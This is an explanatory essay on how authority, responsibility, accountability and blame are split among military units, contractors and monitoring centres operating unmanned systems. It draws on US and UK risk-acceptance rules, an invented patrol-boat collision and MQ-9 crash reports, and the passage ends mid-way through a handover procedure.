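# How risk and blame move between military units that operate unmanned systems, and who monitors the safe limits

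## How can responsibility for an unmanned system move between units?

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vessel or vehicle with no one aboard controlling it. A person may steer it remotely, or its own software may. The captain of an ordinary patrol boat reads the weather, watches the gauges, gives the helm orders and can stop the engines, all from one bridge. On an unmanned boat, those jobs may be split among people, some of them civilians, who work in different places under different commanders. After an accident, it may then be hard to tell who was responsible for preventing it, and the blame may fall on someone who could have done very little.

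### A boat with four parties

In an invented example, squadron A owns an uncrewed patrol boat, maintains it and trains a detachment of six people to run it. For three months, the squadron lends the boat and the detachment to task group B, a few warships guarding a strait. The detachment works from a console aboard B's flagship. Shore centre C, 2,000 kilometres away, checks the boat's engine, radar and navigation data for faults. C is therefore a monitoring group, meaning people outside the operating crew who watch a system's data. Company D wrote the navigation software and sends updates.

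A, B and C are units, meaning bodies of people under one commander. D is a contractor. An echelon is a level in the chain of command, such as crew, squadron, task group or theatre headquarters. Echelons exist partly to settle who decides what, but good communications let higher echelons intervene in decisions that belong to lower ones. McGeehan's *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1* repeats the historian Martin van Creveld's description of a company commander in a firefight in Vietnam. His battalion commander circled overhead in a helicopter, with the brigade commander a thousand feet above that and the division commander higher still, and each wanted the men on the ground to tune to his frequency and explain what was happening. A live feed from an uncrewed boat lets senior commanders watch an operation without being nearby.

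The military word for the loan of the boat is attachment. In the US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), to attach a unit is to place it in another organization on a "relatively temporary" basis, and to assign it is to do so more or less permanently. How much say B gets over the boat depends on the kind of control that comes with the loan. The US Army's *Command & Support Relationships*, a reference chart, sets out the main kinds:

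- Operational control (OPCON) lets B's commander organize and employ the borrowed force and set its tasks and objectives. By itself it does not cover logistics, administration, discipline, internal organization or unit training.
- Tactical control (TACON) is narrower. B may direct the boat's movements as far as a given task requires.
- Administrative control (ADCON) is authority over administration and support. The parent unit, here squadron A, keeps it under both OPCON and TACON.

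So B's commander can send the boat into the strait tonight, but OPCON gives him no say in how often the detachment practises avoiding collisions. If the squadron treats software as maintenance, he also has no say in when D's updates are installed.

In *Understanding OPCON*, Berry (2010) complained that many officers mistook operational control for permission to break up a force that someone had lent them. He read joint doctrine, which covers all the US services, as giving no such permission, though he wished it made the point more clearly. He argued that a commander cannot assume an authority merely because nobody has forbidden it. On his reading, B's commander could not send three of the six operators to another ship without asking. The Army seems to expect some confusion, since the chart has commanders check whether a unit is using "non-doctrinal terms" for the relationship and, if so,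 whether all parties understand their roles. The *C2 insights paper* (2007) similarly advises spelling out who positions forces held under tactical control, who sets their priorities and who approves their missions.

### Authority, responsibility, accountability and blame

In ordinary speech, "the captain is responsible" can mean that the captain may decide, that he must act, that he will have to explain himself afterwards, or that what happened was his fault. For a captain on his own bridge, all four are usually true, so the ambiguity does no harm. With the patrol boat, they apply to different people, so each needs its own term. Authority belongs to whoever may decide, responsibility to whoever must act, accountability to whoever must answer for the result, and blame to whoever people fault for it.

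The US Department of Defense dictionary is little help here because it defines "accountability" only as the duty to keep accurate records of property, documents or funds. In that sense, squadron A is accountable for the boat if it must keep the boat's records. In *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, Cipher Brief columnist Joey Gagnard divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and defines responsibility as the legal and ethical obligation for everything a unit does or fails to do. His definition uses one word for both the duty to act and the duty to answer for what happens.

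Suppose company D issues an update that changes how the radar filters out small contacts, with a note that nobody has yet tested it in high waves. Squadron A's maintenance office loads the update and files the note. Two nights later, in rough water, an analyst at centre C notices that the boat is detecting small wooden craft very late. Her standing orders are to report anomalies to the boat's owner, so she emails squadron A, where the office is shut. The boat hits a fishing vessel and injures two men.

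B's commander had the authority to recall the boat but knew nothing of the note or the email. C was responsible for reporting the late radar contacts, and its analyst did what her orders required. The fleet holds squadron A's commander accountable because he sent the boat out with that software. The newspapers blame company D, although it had given a warning, because "software glitch" is short enough for a headline. If the analyst had telephoned B's flagship, B's commander would have had the duty to act as well as the authority.

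US Navy regulations work strongly against this scattering of responsibility. *The Commanding Officer*, a subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes a commanding officer's responsibility for the command "absolute" and gives the officer authority to match. The officer may delegate the execution of details to someone else, who then also has a duty, but delegating in no way relieves the officer of continued responsibility for the safety of the entire command (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

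Absolute responsibility is a good rule for one ship, but for a lent boat much depends on an exception in the same passage, which says responsibility is absolute except to the extent that competent authority relieves the officer of it. Somebody has to write down which parts of the boat's safety squadron A is still responsible for and which it gives up. If nobody does, two commanders can each hold absolute responsibility for their own command and each assume that the other is responsible for the boat's software. The provisions also apply, where pertinent, to officers in charge, including petty officers in that role, so the head of the six-person detachment may be a third person in this position.

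Fear of blame can shift authority from subordinates to their seniors. McGeehan quotes a 1941 message in which Admiral King complained that senior officers were telling subordinates how to do things as well as what to do. King wrote that one cause was the seniors' fear that a subordinate's mistake would count against them and cost them promotion.

### The safe operating envelope

The invented boat's safe operating envelope is the set of conditions and limits within which someone has shown that it operates at acceptable risk. The envelope might look like this.

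| Condition | Limit | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Sea state | Waves no higher than 2.5 metres | B's ships nearby |
| Traffic density | No more than ten vessels within five nautical miles | The detachment, if the radar picks the vessels up |
| Communications | No gap in the control link longer than 30 seconds | The detachment, and C when its data stops |
| Software | Version 3.1, the version that passed its trials | Company D and A's maintenance office |

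No single party has a good view of all four rows, and the limits depend on one another. Trials showed that version 3.1 could cope with ten vessels in 2.5-metre waves, but B can infer little from them about version 3.2 in the same water. In the story, the boat left its envelope while tied to a pier, when a technician in squadron A pressed a key. The people who then took it to sea could not see this from the console.

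The same applies to software. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), the main American guidance on designing and running these systems safely, uses the first flight of the Ariane V rocket in 1996 to show that a component proven safe in one application cannot be assumed safe in another. The rocket carried a software module from Ariane IV that only aligned the guidance system on the launch pad and had no function in flight. The module failed when it tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. The on-board computer then received a diagnostic pattern in place of guidance data, and the rocket swung its nozzles fully over and destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch.

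In the same guide, the Department recommends that the program office, which buys and develops a system, document the environments and scenarios it designed the system for and warn operators when someone uses the system outside them. This is close to a duty to publish the envelope, but it brings in a fifth party, and the warning goes to the operators, while B's commander has the power to cancel the patrol. The guide is also advisory, and nearly all its recommendations use the word "should".

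The guide defines a safe state in two ways. In the main text, it is a state that poses an acceptable level of risk for the operating mode and environment. Armed weapons are therefore unsafe in storage but safe in an engagement, though the Department adds that they are not safe for the enemy. In the glossary, a safe state is one in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. Only the first definition is useful for a patrol boat, because a vessel of several tonnes can always do harm while it is moving. The first definition also requires someone to accept the risk. Risk acceptance is a formal decision to operate despite a known remaining risk, made by someone with the rank or office to do so.

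The kind of risk also matters. Danger to people is the chance that the boat kills or injures someone. Danger to the mission is the chance that smugglers get through the strait because the boat was broken, lost or in port. The Department's definition of safety covers death, injury, occupational illness, loss of or damage to equipment and property, and damage to the environment. It therefore includes losing the boat, even if no one gets hurt, but not failing to catch a smuggler. Where the choice is between losing an unmanned system and endangering personnel, the Department puts personnel first. However, it wrote that precept for unmanned systems working alongside manned ones, mainly with friendly forces in mind, so the precept applies less obviously to fishermen.

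The two dangers tend to fall on different parties. If B's commander recalls the boat in rough weather, he is left with a gap in his own patrol line, but if he leaves it out, most of the danger falls on people who do not work for him. On a manned boat, his own sailors would share that danger.

### Who commands and who controls

In US Navy doctrine, as McGeehan quotes it, a commander commands by deciding what must be done and controls by monitoring and influencing the action. The glossary of the US Department of Defense guide has a term for whoever fills each role. The command entity is always a human and has authority over the system. This person can authorize a control entity and can withdraw or transfer that authorization at any time. The control entity is the human or software that the command entity has authorized to run the system's functions. An operator is a human control entity.

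On the patrol boat, B's commander is the command entity, and the sailor at the console is the control entity and therefore the operator. A handover is the transfer of control from one crew, station or unit to another, such as when she goes off watch and a colleague takes over. If she switches the boat to autonomous navigation with the commander's permission, the software becomes the control entity. On a strict reading of the glossary, she is then no longer the operator, even though she is still at the console. But other passages in the guide call for an operator who can take control or order the software to abort the mission, and the Department presumably means her.

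The guide is less precise elsewhere. Its introduction allows a control entity to authorize another control entity and to withdraw or transfer that authorization, so software could in principle hand the boat on to other software. The notes to a precept on secure control describe the command entity as the one that "exercises immediate control", which on this boat would be the sailor, not the commander. The glossary's definition is the clearest and the best one to follow. Still, B's staff and squadron A's staff could each quote the guide accurately and name different people, even though the Department treats clear identification of the control entity in every phase of an operation as fundamental.

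Software can hold control, but it cannot be accountable in any useful sense, since an inquiry cannot call it to give evidence or end its career. Gagnard writes that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command, and that all responsibility for the mission stays with the commander. This is consistent with the Navy rule on who must answer, but it leaves open whether the commander had any real chance of preventing what he answers for.

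### When a shift is proper

Risk shifting means moving exposure to harm, or the duty to manage it, from one party to another, with or without the other's agreement. It is not wrong in itself. Navies, for example, take crews off patrol boats partly to shift risk away from sailors. Blame shifting means moving fault for a bad outcome to a party that had less control over it, which is hard to justify.

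A transfer of duty is proper if the receiving party knowingly accepts the duty and is at least as well placed to carry it out as the party giving it up. The receiving party needs the information to anticipate problems and the means to act on them. If the duty is to prevent harm, those means include stop authority, the recognized power to halt the system or end its mission. If any of these conditions is missing, the transfer changes who is formally responsible but doesn't reduce the danger.

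Suppose B's commander writes in his orders that "centre C will monitor the boat's safe limits". This could work very well if C's analysts have live data, a copy of D's release notes, a direct line to the console and the power to order the boat to stop, and if C's commander confirms that he has enough people. The analysts know the engine and radar data better than anyone afloat, are not tired and have no patrol line to worry about, so B would have delegated to someone better placed. But if the data arrives ten minutes late, one analyst is covering nine boats, C has never seen the release notes, and C's commander learns of the order only when investigators show it to him, the same order only ensures that there will be someone to blame.

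Parts of this test already appear in a US Department of Defense guide. The department wants a control entity to have, among other things, weather information, known anomalies and data showing whether the vehicle is within its defined operating criteria. It wants only authorized, qualified and trained people to operate the system, and it wants the operator to be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible", which leaves much open to interpretation. These provisions all serve whoever has control. None of the guide's 36 precepts, as worded, mentions people who watch without controlling, as C does.

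The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, addressed a similar question for civilian ships in 2026, when it adopted a code for autonomous ships. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, asks under what conditions a human can remain "genuinely responsible" once control actions are divided. The code's requirements for the crew, aboard or remote, give part of the answer. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*, the crew should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, and intervene or override it if necessary. The crew therefore needs both information and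 the means to act on it. The code does not bind navies, or for now anyone else. The US Coast Guard (2026) describes it as non-mandatory, in force since 1 July 2026, and written for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

The consent part of the test is hard to apply within the military because Centre C cannot refuse a lawful order the way Company D can refuse a contract. For a unit, consent has to mean something weaker, such as the commander knowing what he is taking on and having had the chance to say that he lacks the people or the data for it. The fishermen in the strait do not get even that. Nobody asked them before part of the danger that squadron A's sailors used to share moved to them.

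## Who accepts the risk of operating the system?

Nobody asked the fishermen whether they accepted the risk, but under US rules the appropriate official must accept it in writing before the military may expose them to it. This requirement comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the standard that American military engineers have used since 2012 to find hazards in equipment and decide what to do about them. It applies to known hazards to people, equipment or the environment, and engineers looking for hazards must consider the public as well as service members.

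MIL-STD-882E is still in use. The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the same document with amendments called Change 1, which added a definition of civilian harm. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement issued in May, still uses the standard. A working group has looked for a non-government standard to replace it. Slides from a National Defense Industrial Association (2023) conference list ten elements that any replacement would need, including a formal requirement to accept risk.

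### From hazard to signature

Suppose the invented patrol boat's radar may fail to show a small wooden craft in rough water. The program office takes that hazard through eight steps:

1. It writes down how it will manage hazards, including who will accept them.
2. It identifies the radar hazard and enters it in a tracking system.
3. It rates how bad a collision could be and how likely one is.
4. It lists possible fixes and estimates how much each would help.
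5. It chooses among them and applies them.
6. It checks by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that they work.
7. The right official accepts whatever risk remains.
8. The office watches for new or changed hazards for as long as the boat is in service.

The Department of Defense ranks the possible fixes by how well they work. The best is to design the hazard out, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding a protective device and adding a warning. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. For the boat, a better radar would rank above an alarm, and an alarm above a line in the manual forbidding patrols in waves over 2.5 metres. Each step down the list leaves more work to the crew. The program office can add the line to the manual with little effort, but the crew has to obey it at night while holding a patrol line. Where a hazard could kill or cause serious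 injury, the Department tells programs to avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

Severity has four categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal mishaps cause people to miss work and negligible ones do not, and both have lower financial limits. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so running down one fisherman gets the same rating as sinking a ferry.

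Probability has five levels, plus a sixth, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that sixth level. Severity and probability together determine the risk level. The figures in the first column come from an optional appendix, and a program may use others if it documents them.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
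| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 up to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

*DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, assigns authority to accept a risk according to its level. The program manager accepts low and medium risks. The program executive officer, who normally oversees a group of programs, accepts serious risks, and the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a military service, accepts high risks. When services share a program, the lead service has the authority to accept risk, so an Army official may accept a risk that sailors will face.

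All these officials work in acquisition, and none of them will be in the strait, so a user's representative also takes part in the decision. When a system enters service, the representative is a command or agency formally designated to speak for its users. For a test or demonstration, it is the command responsible for everyone and everything the event exposes to risk. The representative must be at the same level as the official who accepts the risk, presumably so that a senior official does not intimidate a junior representative, and must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

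Medium risks don't need the representative's concurrence, although the representative should still be part of the process. An improbable hazard that could kill someone is a medium risk in the table, so the program manager can accept it alone. The representative also speaks for users in general, and task group B may never have met the command that agreed on its behalf. The fishermen have no representative, although the standard covers harm to them.

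The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The definition is circular, but it is useful because anyone who later asks why a risk was acceptable should be able to find out who accepted it and when.

### What happens with software

The Department concedes that the matrix works badly for software. Engineers cannot use past data to estimate how often a new software function will fail, the way they can for a pump. So the standard replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has. The highest of its five levels covers software that controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe detection and intervention. The second level covers software that controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, and software that displays information on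 which an operator must act at once. The lowest level covers software with no bearing on safety. The degree of control and the severity of the possible mishap determine how much analysis and testing the software needs.

The patrol boat's radar software probably belongs on one of the top two steps. Because a collision could kill someone, the software needs the most thorough treatment on either step. The program must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If some of that work is missing, the program office must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a case for accepting a high risk.

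Nobody had tested company D's update in high waves. Such tests surely should be required for a boat with a wave limit. If they were, only the service's acquisition executive could have accepted the risk of sending the boat to sea without them, and only after the user's representative had formally agreed. Instead, a technician in squadron A loaded the update.

The US Department of Defense's 2021 guide for unmanned systems similarly recommends that the program office assess design changes and upgrades for safety, and that the risk acceptance authority approve any added risk when a program departs from the guide's precepts. It also explains that this is getting harder because developers now produce new software versions quickly to meet urgent requests from units, and safety engineers have to keep pace.

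### The commander's decision

The program's officials decide whether the boat, used as intended, is safe enough to put into service, while B's commander decides whether tonight's patrol is worth the danger. The commander's decision depends on the weather, the smugglers and the state of the crew, and a program office ashore can know little about any of them. The US services teach commanders to identify the hazards, assess them, choose controls and decide, apply the controls, then supervise. The decision should rest with someone senior enough for the size of the risk, and nobody should accept a risk that brings no benefit.

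So it makes sense to have two decisions, but the second depends on the first, and the person making the second may know little about the first. A program manager accepts the risk of a particular configuration, used in particular ways and surroundings. Suppose he rated a collision as remote on the assumption that each boat would patrol for 200 hours a year in light traffic. B runs the boat for 20 hours a day, or 1,800 hours over a 90-day loan, which is nine times the assumed yearly use. B's commander has broken no rule and may never have heard the figure of 200. He knows the Navy has approved the boat and reasonably assumes that the approval covers his use of it.

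The reverse can also happen, when each side relies on a precaution it believes the other is taking. A program manager may accept a hazard because trained operators will watch for small craft on the camera, while B's commander, short of people, lets the software keep watch because the Navy has accepted the boat as safe.

The Department of Defense tries to connect the two. After a system enters service, the program office must consider changes in its users, software and missions, along with mishap and health data, and have procedures for telling the people who manage risk about such changes. Lending the boat to B changed both its users and its mission. If data show that a known hazard is worse than previously thought, someone with the right authority must accept the revised risk. The email from centre C's analyst about late radar contacts contained this sort of data, but her orders were to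 send it to the boat's owner. The standard also requires the program office and the "user community" to keep communicating effectively, but its general requirements do not oblige the office to send its hazard records to a commander who borrows a boat.

The program manager and B's commander also have different incentives. Under the standard, the program manager must report credibly on cost, schedule and performance, and programs reduce risk within the limits of those three, while B's commander is accountable for the strait.

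### Duty holders in Britain

Britain developed its system for accepting risk after an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, published the independent Nimrod Review in October 2009. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that it was safe to fly. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, and had missed serious dangers. He also criticized the airworthiness system as so complicated that it was hard to tell who was in charge of what.

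Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, date the UK's duty holder structures from that report. A duty holder is a named person accountable for the safety of a specific high-risk activity. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), which took effect on 1 September, sets out today's roles and sits alongside JSP 815, the publication that contains the duty holding rules and the wider safety management system. There are four kinds of duty holder:

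- The Executive Duty Holder is one of the most senior leaders in defence, such as the Chief of the Defence Staff, and holds the role by virtue of office, for specified activities only.
- The Senior Duty Holder is typically the head of a military command, such as the Royal Navy.
- The Operating Duty Holder provides senior management oversight of the activity.
- The Delivery Duty Holder supervises it from day to day.

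The last three must be appointed in writing and must accept in writing, which is close to the weak sort of consent that military units can give. The Ministry of Defence says the purpose of duty holding is to align accountability for risk with the authority, resources and escalation routes needed to manage it. A duty holder who can neither fix a problem nor pay for someone else to fix it is meant to have someone to escalate it to.

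Under the British test, risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until any further measure would cost grossly more than its benefit. The risk must also be tolerable, which the Ministry distinguishes from "acceptable". Society tolerates a risk to secure some benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it properly. In the American system, a signature makes a risk acceptable, but a British duty holder who signs could still be wrong if a cheap fix was available and nobody used it.

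If senior leaders lack the means to reduce a risk that far, escalation is mandatory and "must not be delayed by attempts to resolve funding locally". But under the same section, those managing a risk should first rearrange their own priorities and budgets. The Ministry doesn't specify how many days they may spend on this, so it is unclear whether an officer who looks for money in his own budget for six weeks is following the second instruction or breaking the first.

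Some risks must be referred to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of defence. These include any risk that cannot be made both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and any that amounts to a material risk to life or a risk to society. The Executive Duty Holder normally refers them. If time is too short, the Senior Duty Holder can go directly to the minister, as long as the senior leader and the director of defence safety are informed. The activity should stop in the meantime, unless there is an overwhelming operational need that ministers have already endorsed.

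This looks stronger than the American arrangement because a single line of named people runs from the operator at the console to the cabinet. But the document is only five weeks old, so it cannot show how well that line works in practice. Defence can also choose whether to apply duty holding to high-risk activities, so someone must first decide that the patrol boat counts as one. If the boat then moves from squadron A to task group B, someone must also decide whether the Delivery Duty Holder moves with it.

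Spayne and colleagues doubt that the structure suits highly autonomous systems. In Britain, equipment authorities establish that a machine is safe to operate and training authorities see that people operate it safely, much as a car needs a roadworthiness test and a driver needs a licence. The commanding officer brings the two together. Neither fully covers software that makes its own judgements, so Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". Most of the 20 people they interviewed from the Ministry and industry also confused automated systems, which follow fixed logic, with autonomous ones, a mistake that would make it hard to call anyone's acceptance of the risk informed.

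### When a commanding officer breaks a limit

In exceptional cases, British warships may operate outside the rules for military gain. According to Spayne and colleagues, commanding officers manage the minor risks of doing so and refer major ones up the chain to a duty holder senior enough to tolerate that much risk to life. If there is no time to ask, a commanding officer may deliberately breach a limit without consent, provided the breach is justifiable. The commanding officer is then accountable for it, however great the risk to life.

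B's commander in the Royal Navy might send the patrol boat out in 3.5-metre waves, above its 2.5-metre limit, because a fast craft is heading for one of his ships and nothing else can block it. The rule lets him act first and explain later if he has only four minutes, but it protects him much less if he learned of the threat the day before, because he could have asked beforehand. In cases between these, he has to judge whether he has time to ask, and the people who review his judgement will have several months to consider it.

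This rule is sensible in an emergency, because somebody has to be able to act, and making that person answer for the decision discourages commanders from claiming emergencies too readily. However, it assumes that the officer knows about the limit he is breaking. In the collision with the fishing vessel, the boat was outside its envelope because of an update that B's commander had never heard of, so he could not have weighed the breach against any military gain. A rule about deliberate breaches doesn't cover that case, and the inquiry would have to ask who should have told him about the update.

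### The July 2025 drone memorandum

British rules send large risks up to more senior people. In a memorandum of 10 July 2025, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved some decisions down to less senior officers. He rescinded policies that he blamed for restricting production and access, and let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones themselves, including 3D-printed prototypes and commercial models that met the legal restrictions on foreign parts. He also directed the services to treat drones of up to about 25 kilograms as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft.

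Hegseth pointed to Ukraine, where drones were causing most of the casualties, and to the millions of cheap drones that America's adversaries make each year. He argued that because the technology was changing so fast, avoiding risk had become the main risk. This argument has considerable merit. A unit that waits three years for a perfectly documented drone also accepts the risk of fighting without one, which no hazard tracking system records. Colonels also know far better than a distant program office what their soldiers need.

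Buying a drone and accepting its hazards are separate jobs, and the 2020 instruction assigns the job of accepting hazards to three acquisition offices, none of which a brigade normally has. If a colonel buys 40 drones from a catalogue, it may be unclear who the program manager is, who has checked for hazards, and who will hear if another brigade's drone of the same model catches fire. The US Department of Defense's guide recommends a safety assessment for off-the-shelf items as well as purpose-built ones.

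Calling drones consumables could also mislead people about the danger, because a drone's price doesn't determine how much it can hurt someone. Losing a $5,000 drone is negligible on the severity scale. But if the same drone carries explosives, or falls on someone's head from 100 metres, it can kill, and then it belongs in the catastrophic category with a fighter jet.

Some of the buying that followed was still central. In late 2025, the Pentagon set up a Drone Dominance program to spend about $1 billion in four phases, choosing suppliers through competitive trials and ordering in bulk. A central purchase at least leaves one office that could track a model's hazards across all the units flying it, which may not exist when purchases are scattered.

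### Small risks that add up

The missing office matters because small risks add up. Suppose each flight, or sortie, of a certain drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, and twenty units each fly 50 sorties. Each unit has about a 0.5% chance of at least one such accident (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰). The force as a whole flies 1,000 sorties, so its chance is about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

If the injury counts as critical rather than catastrophic, the American tables give a different answer about who should sign, depending on what one counts:

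| Exposure counted | Chance of at least one accident | Probability level | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sortie | 0.01% | Remote | Medium | Program manager |
| One unit, 50 sorties | 0.5% | Occasional | Serious | Program executive officer |
| All 20 units, 1,000 sorties | 9.5% | Probable | High | Component acquisition executive |

The hazard is identical in all three rows. The Department of Defense lets programs measure probability over flight hours, missile firings, the life of one item, years of service and other exposures. It asks them to document their numerical definitions, and its example scale includes a note that fleet size should be defined. It also describes each probability level for both a single item and a whole fleet. A careful program office would therefore notice the 9.5% chance when it first fielded the drone. The office could easily miss it if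 the fleet grew afterwards, or if 20 colonels had each bought their own drones. With 200 such units, the chance of at least one accident rises to about 63%.

A commander who accepts a 0.5% risk for a useful mission is being reasonable. The total risk, a 9.5% chance of one serious injury, may also be worth accepting for what 1,000 sorties achieve in a war. But someone should make that decision, and none of the 20 commanders can, because each knows only about his own 50 flights. They are also unlikely to learn this from experience. In more than 99% of cases, at least 19 of the 20 units will finish without an accident and conclude that their judgement was sound.

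The figures above treat sorties as independent, but drones of one model share their software, so that assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw which injures someone once in every 1,000 sorties, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. The average risk per sortie is still 1 in 10,000, and each unit's chance of an accident is still about 0.5%. The force's chance of at least one accident falls to about 6.3%. However, a single accident proves that the flaw exists, which means every other unit's risk per sortie is ten times what its commander accepted. If 500 sorties remain, the chance of another accident is about 39%, compared with about 5% under the original assumption. The other 19 commanders need to hear about the accident the same day, and somebody has to reopen their decisions to accept the risk.

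Existing arrangements would catch only part of this. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a supplement to its safety rules, requires one of the service's acquisition centres to keep a database of the risks that acquisition executives and program executive officers have accepted, and to give higher safety offices access to it. The database is useful for serious and high risks. But if an office rated the drone hazard sortie by sortie, the risk would come out as medium, a program manager could accept it, and it would not have to appear in the database. The 20 commanders' own decisions would not appear there either, because they aren't acquisition decisions.

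On Britain's Defence Safety Committee, the most senior military and civilian leaders review safety risks across defence and can question how anyone is managing them. The Ministry of Defence says the committee does not decide how to reduce an activity's risk or allocate money for it. Those decisions belong to the senior leaders and, if priorities have to change across defence, to the department's executive committee. Either committee would first have to learn of the problem, and twenty duty holders who each judge a 0.5% risk to be tolerable, and as low as they can reasonably make it, may see nothing to escalate.

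## What changes when control passes to another crew or unit?

Each of the twenty commanders knows which 50 sorties are theirs, but control may pass between several people within a single sortie. The MQ-9A Reaper, a large armed drone, can stay up for about 20 hours, so its crews have to change while it is in the air.

### Five kinds of transfer

The simplest transfer is a shift change, when a new person takes over the same console. Control can also move to another console, or from the crew that launches an aircraft to the crew that flies its mission. An operator can hand control to software and take it back. A commander can also reassign the whole system to another command, which may happen without anyone touching the controls.

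When control passes to another crew or unit, five things should pass with it, or it should be clear who holds them: control itself, knowledge of the system's state, its known faults, its current limits, and the authority to stop it. People usually notice at once if control has not passed, but they may not notice for hours that nobody mentioned a fault.

| Transfer | What must pass along with control | What is easy to leave behind |
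|---|---|---|
| Shift change | State, faults, limits and any new orders, including who can end the mission | Oddities that the outgoing operator has got used to |
| Change of console | The position of every lever and switch, and any faults in either console | Settings that made sense only on the old console |
| Launch crew to mission crew, or back | Faults seen so far, limits for the next phase, the route for a lost link, and who can call the aircraft home | The other crew's preset instructions |
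| Operator to software, or back | What the software may do, who can override it and, on the way back, what has gone wrong | The operator's picture of the surroundings |
| Reassignment to another command | Open faults, limits, accepted risks and the name of whoever can now stop the system | The assumptions behind the accepted risks, and the old address for warnings |

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025), on an MQ-9A that crashed in December 2024, defines a "changeover" as a shift change in which the person in the seat formally briefs the newcomer on the aircraft's status before the newcomer takes over the flying. Crews may be tempted to skip the briefing when the change seems minor. On 31 August 2025, one MQ-9A pilot stood in for another who needed the toilet. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*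 on that aircraft's crash says the testimony did not establish whether anyone gave a briefing. A relief pilot would want to know that the aircraft was on its first flight after an engine change. Whether there was a briefing made no difference to the crash, because chafed wiring inside a fuel control unit had starved the engine of fuel.

A pilot who takes over an aircraft can also inherit a mistake from people who never fly it. *Human Error Doomed Reaper*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that contract technicians misconfigured an MQ-9's throttle settings before a training mission in Nevada. The pilot who did the preflight inspection skipped parts of the checklist and missed the error. A different pilot then flew the aircraft, and it crashed.

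The MQ-9A's launch crew works near the runway and controls the aircraft by direct radio. The mission crew, which may be on another continent, uses a satellite link. This split spares the Air Force from sending every crew overseas, but it adds at least two handovers to a flight that returns safely. Elish (2018) did 14 months of fieldwork among people who run, plan or assess US drone operations. In *24/7*, she argues that such divisions of action and control are neither obvious nor necessary, and took hold only under particular historical conditions.

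Control can also pass to software. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) describes three ways to land an unmanned vehicle. The operator can steer it down, the software can land it with no way for the operator to intervene, or the software can land it while the operator can still disconnect the autopilot. The paper treats the choice among these as a second level of authority. On the invented patrol boat, B's commander should make that choice, but company D's engineers may have made part of it years earlier, when they decided what would make the autopilot disconnect.

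After reassignment, a system's owner and operator can be in different parts of a service. An MQ-9A that crashed in Africa in November 2023 belonged to the 432nd Wing in Nevada, but a launch crew deployed with a special operations squadron was flying it, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released*. Whole units can also be reassigned, and the squadron that flew the August 2025 aircraft later transferred to a different wing. After such a move, somebody has to update the list of people who receive warnings, or the warnings will go to an office with no control over tonight's patrol, as centre C's email did.

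### A sound handover in order

Suppose B's flagship has to leave the strait to refuel, and control of the patrol boat passes to a second detachment aboard a frigate.

The flagship's operator first offers control of the boat to the frigate's crew, early enough that she can keep it if they refuse. The crew must be free to refuse, for example if the frigate's antenna is faulty or its only trained operator is asleep.

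She then briefs the frigate's operator on the boat's position, speed, fuel, software version and faults, the limits in force, and B's orders. She should mention the late radar contacts even if she has stopped worrying about them. She should also say who can stop the boat, because B may have told centre C one thing and the frigate another.

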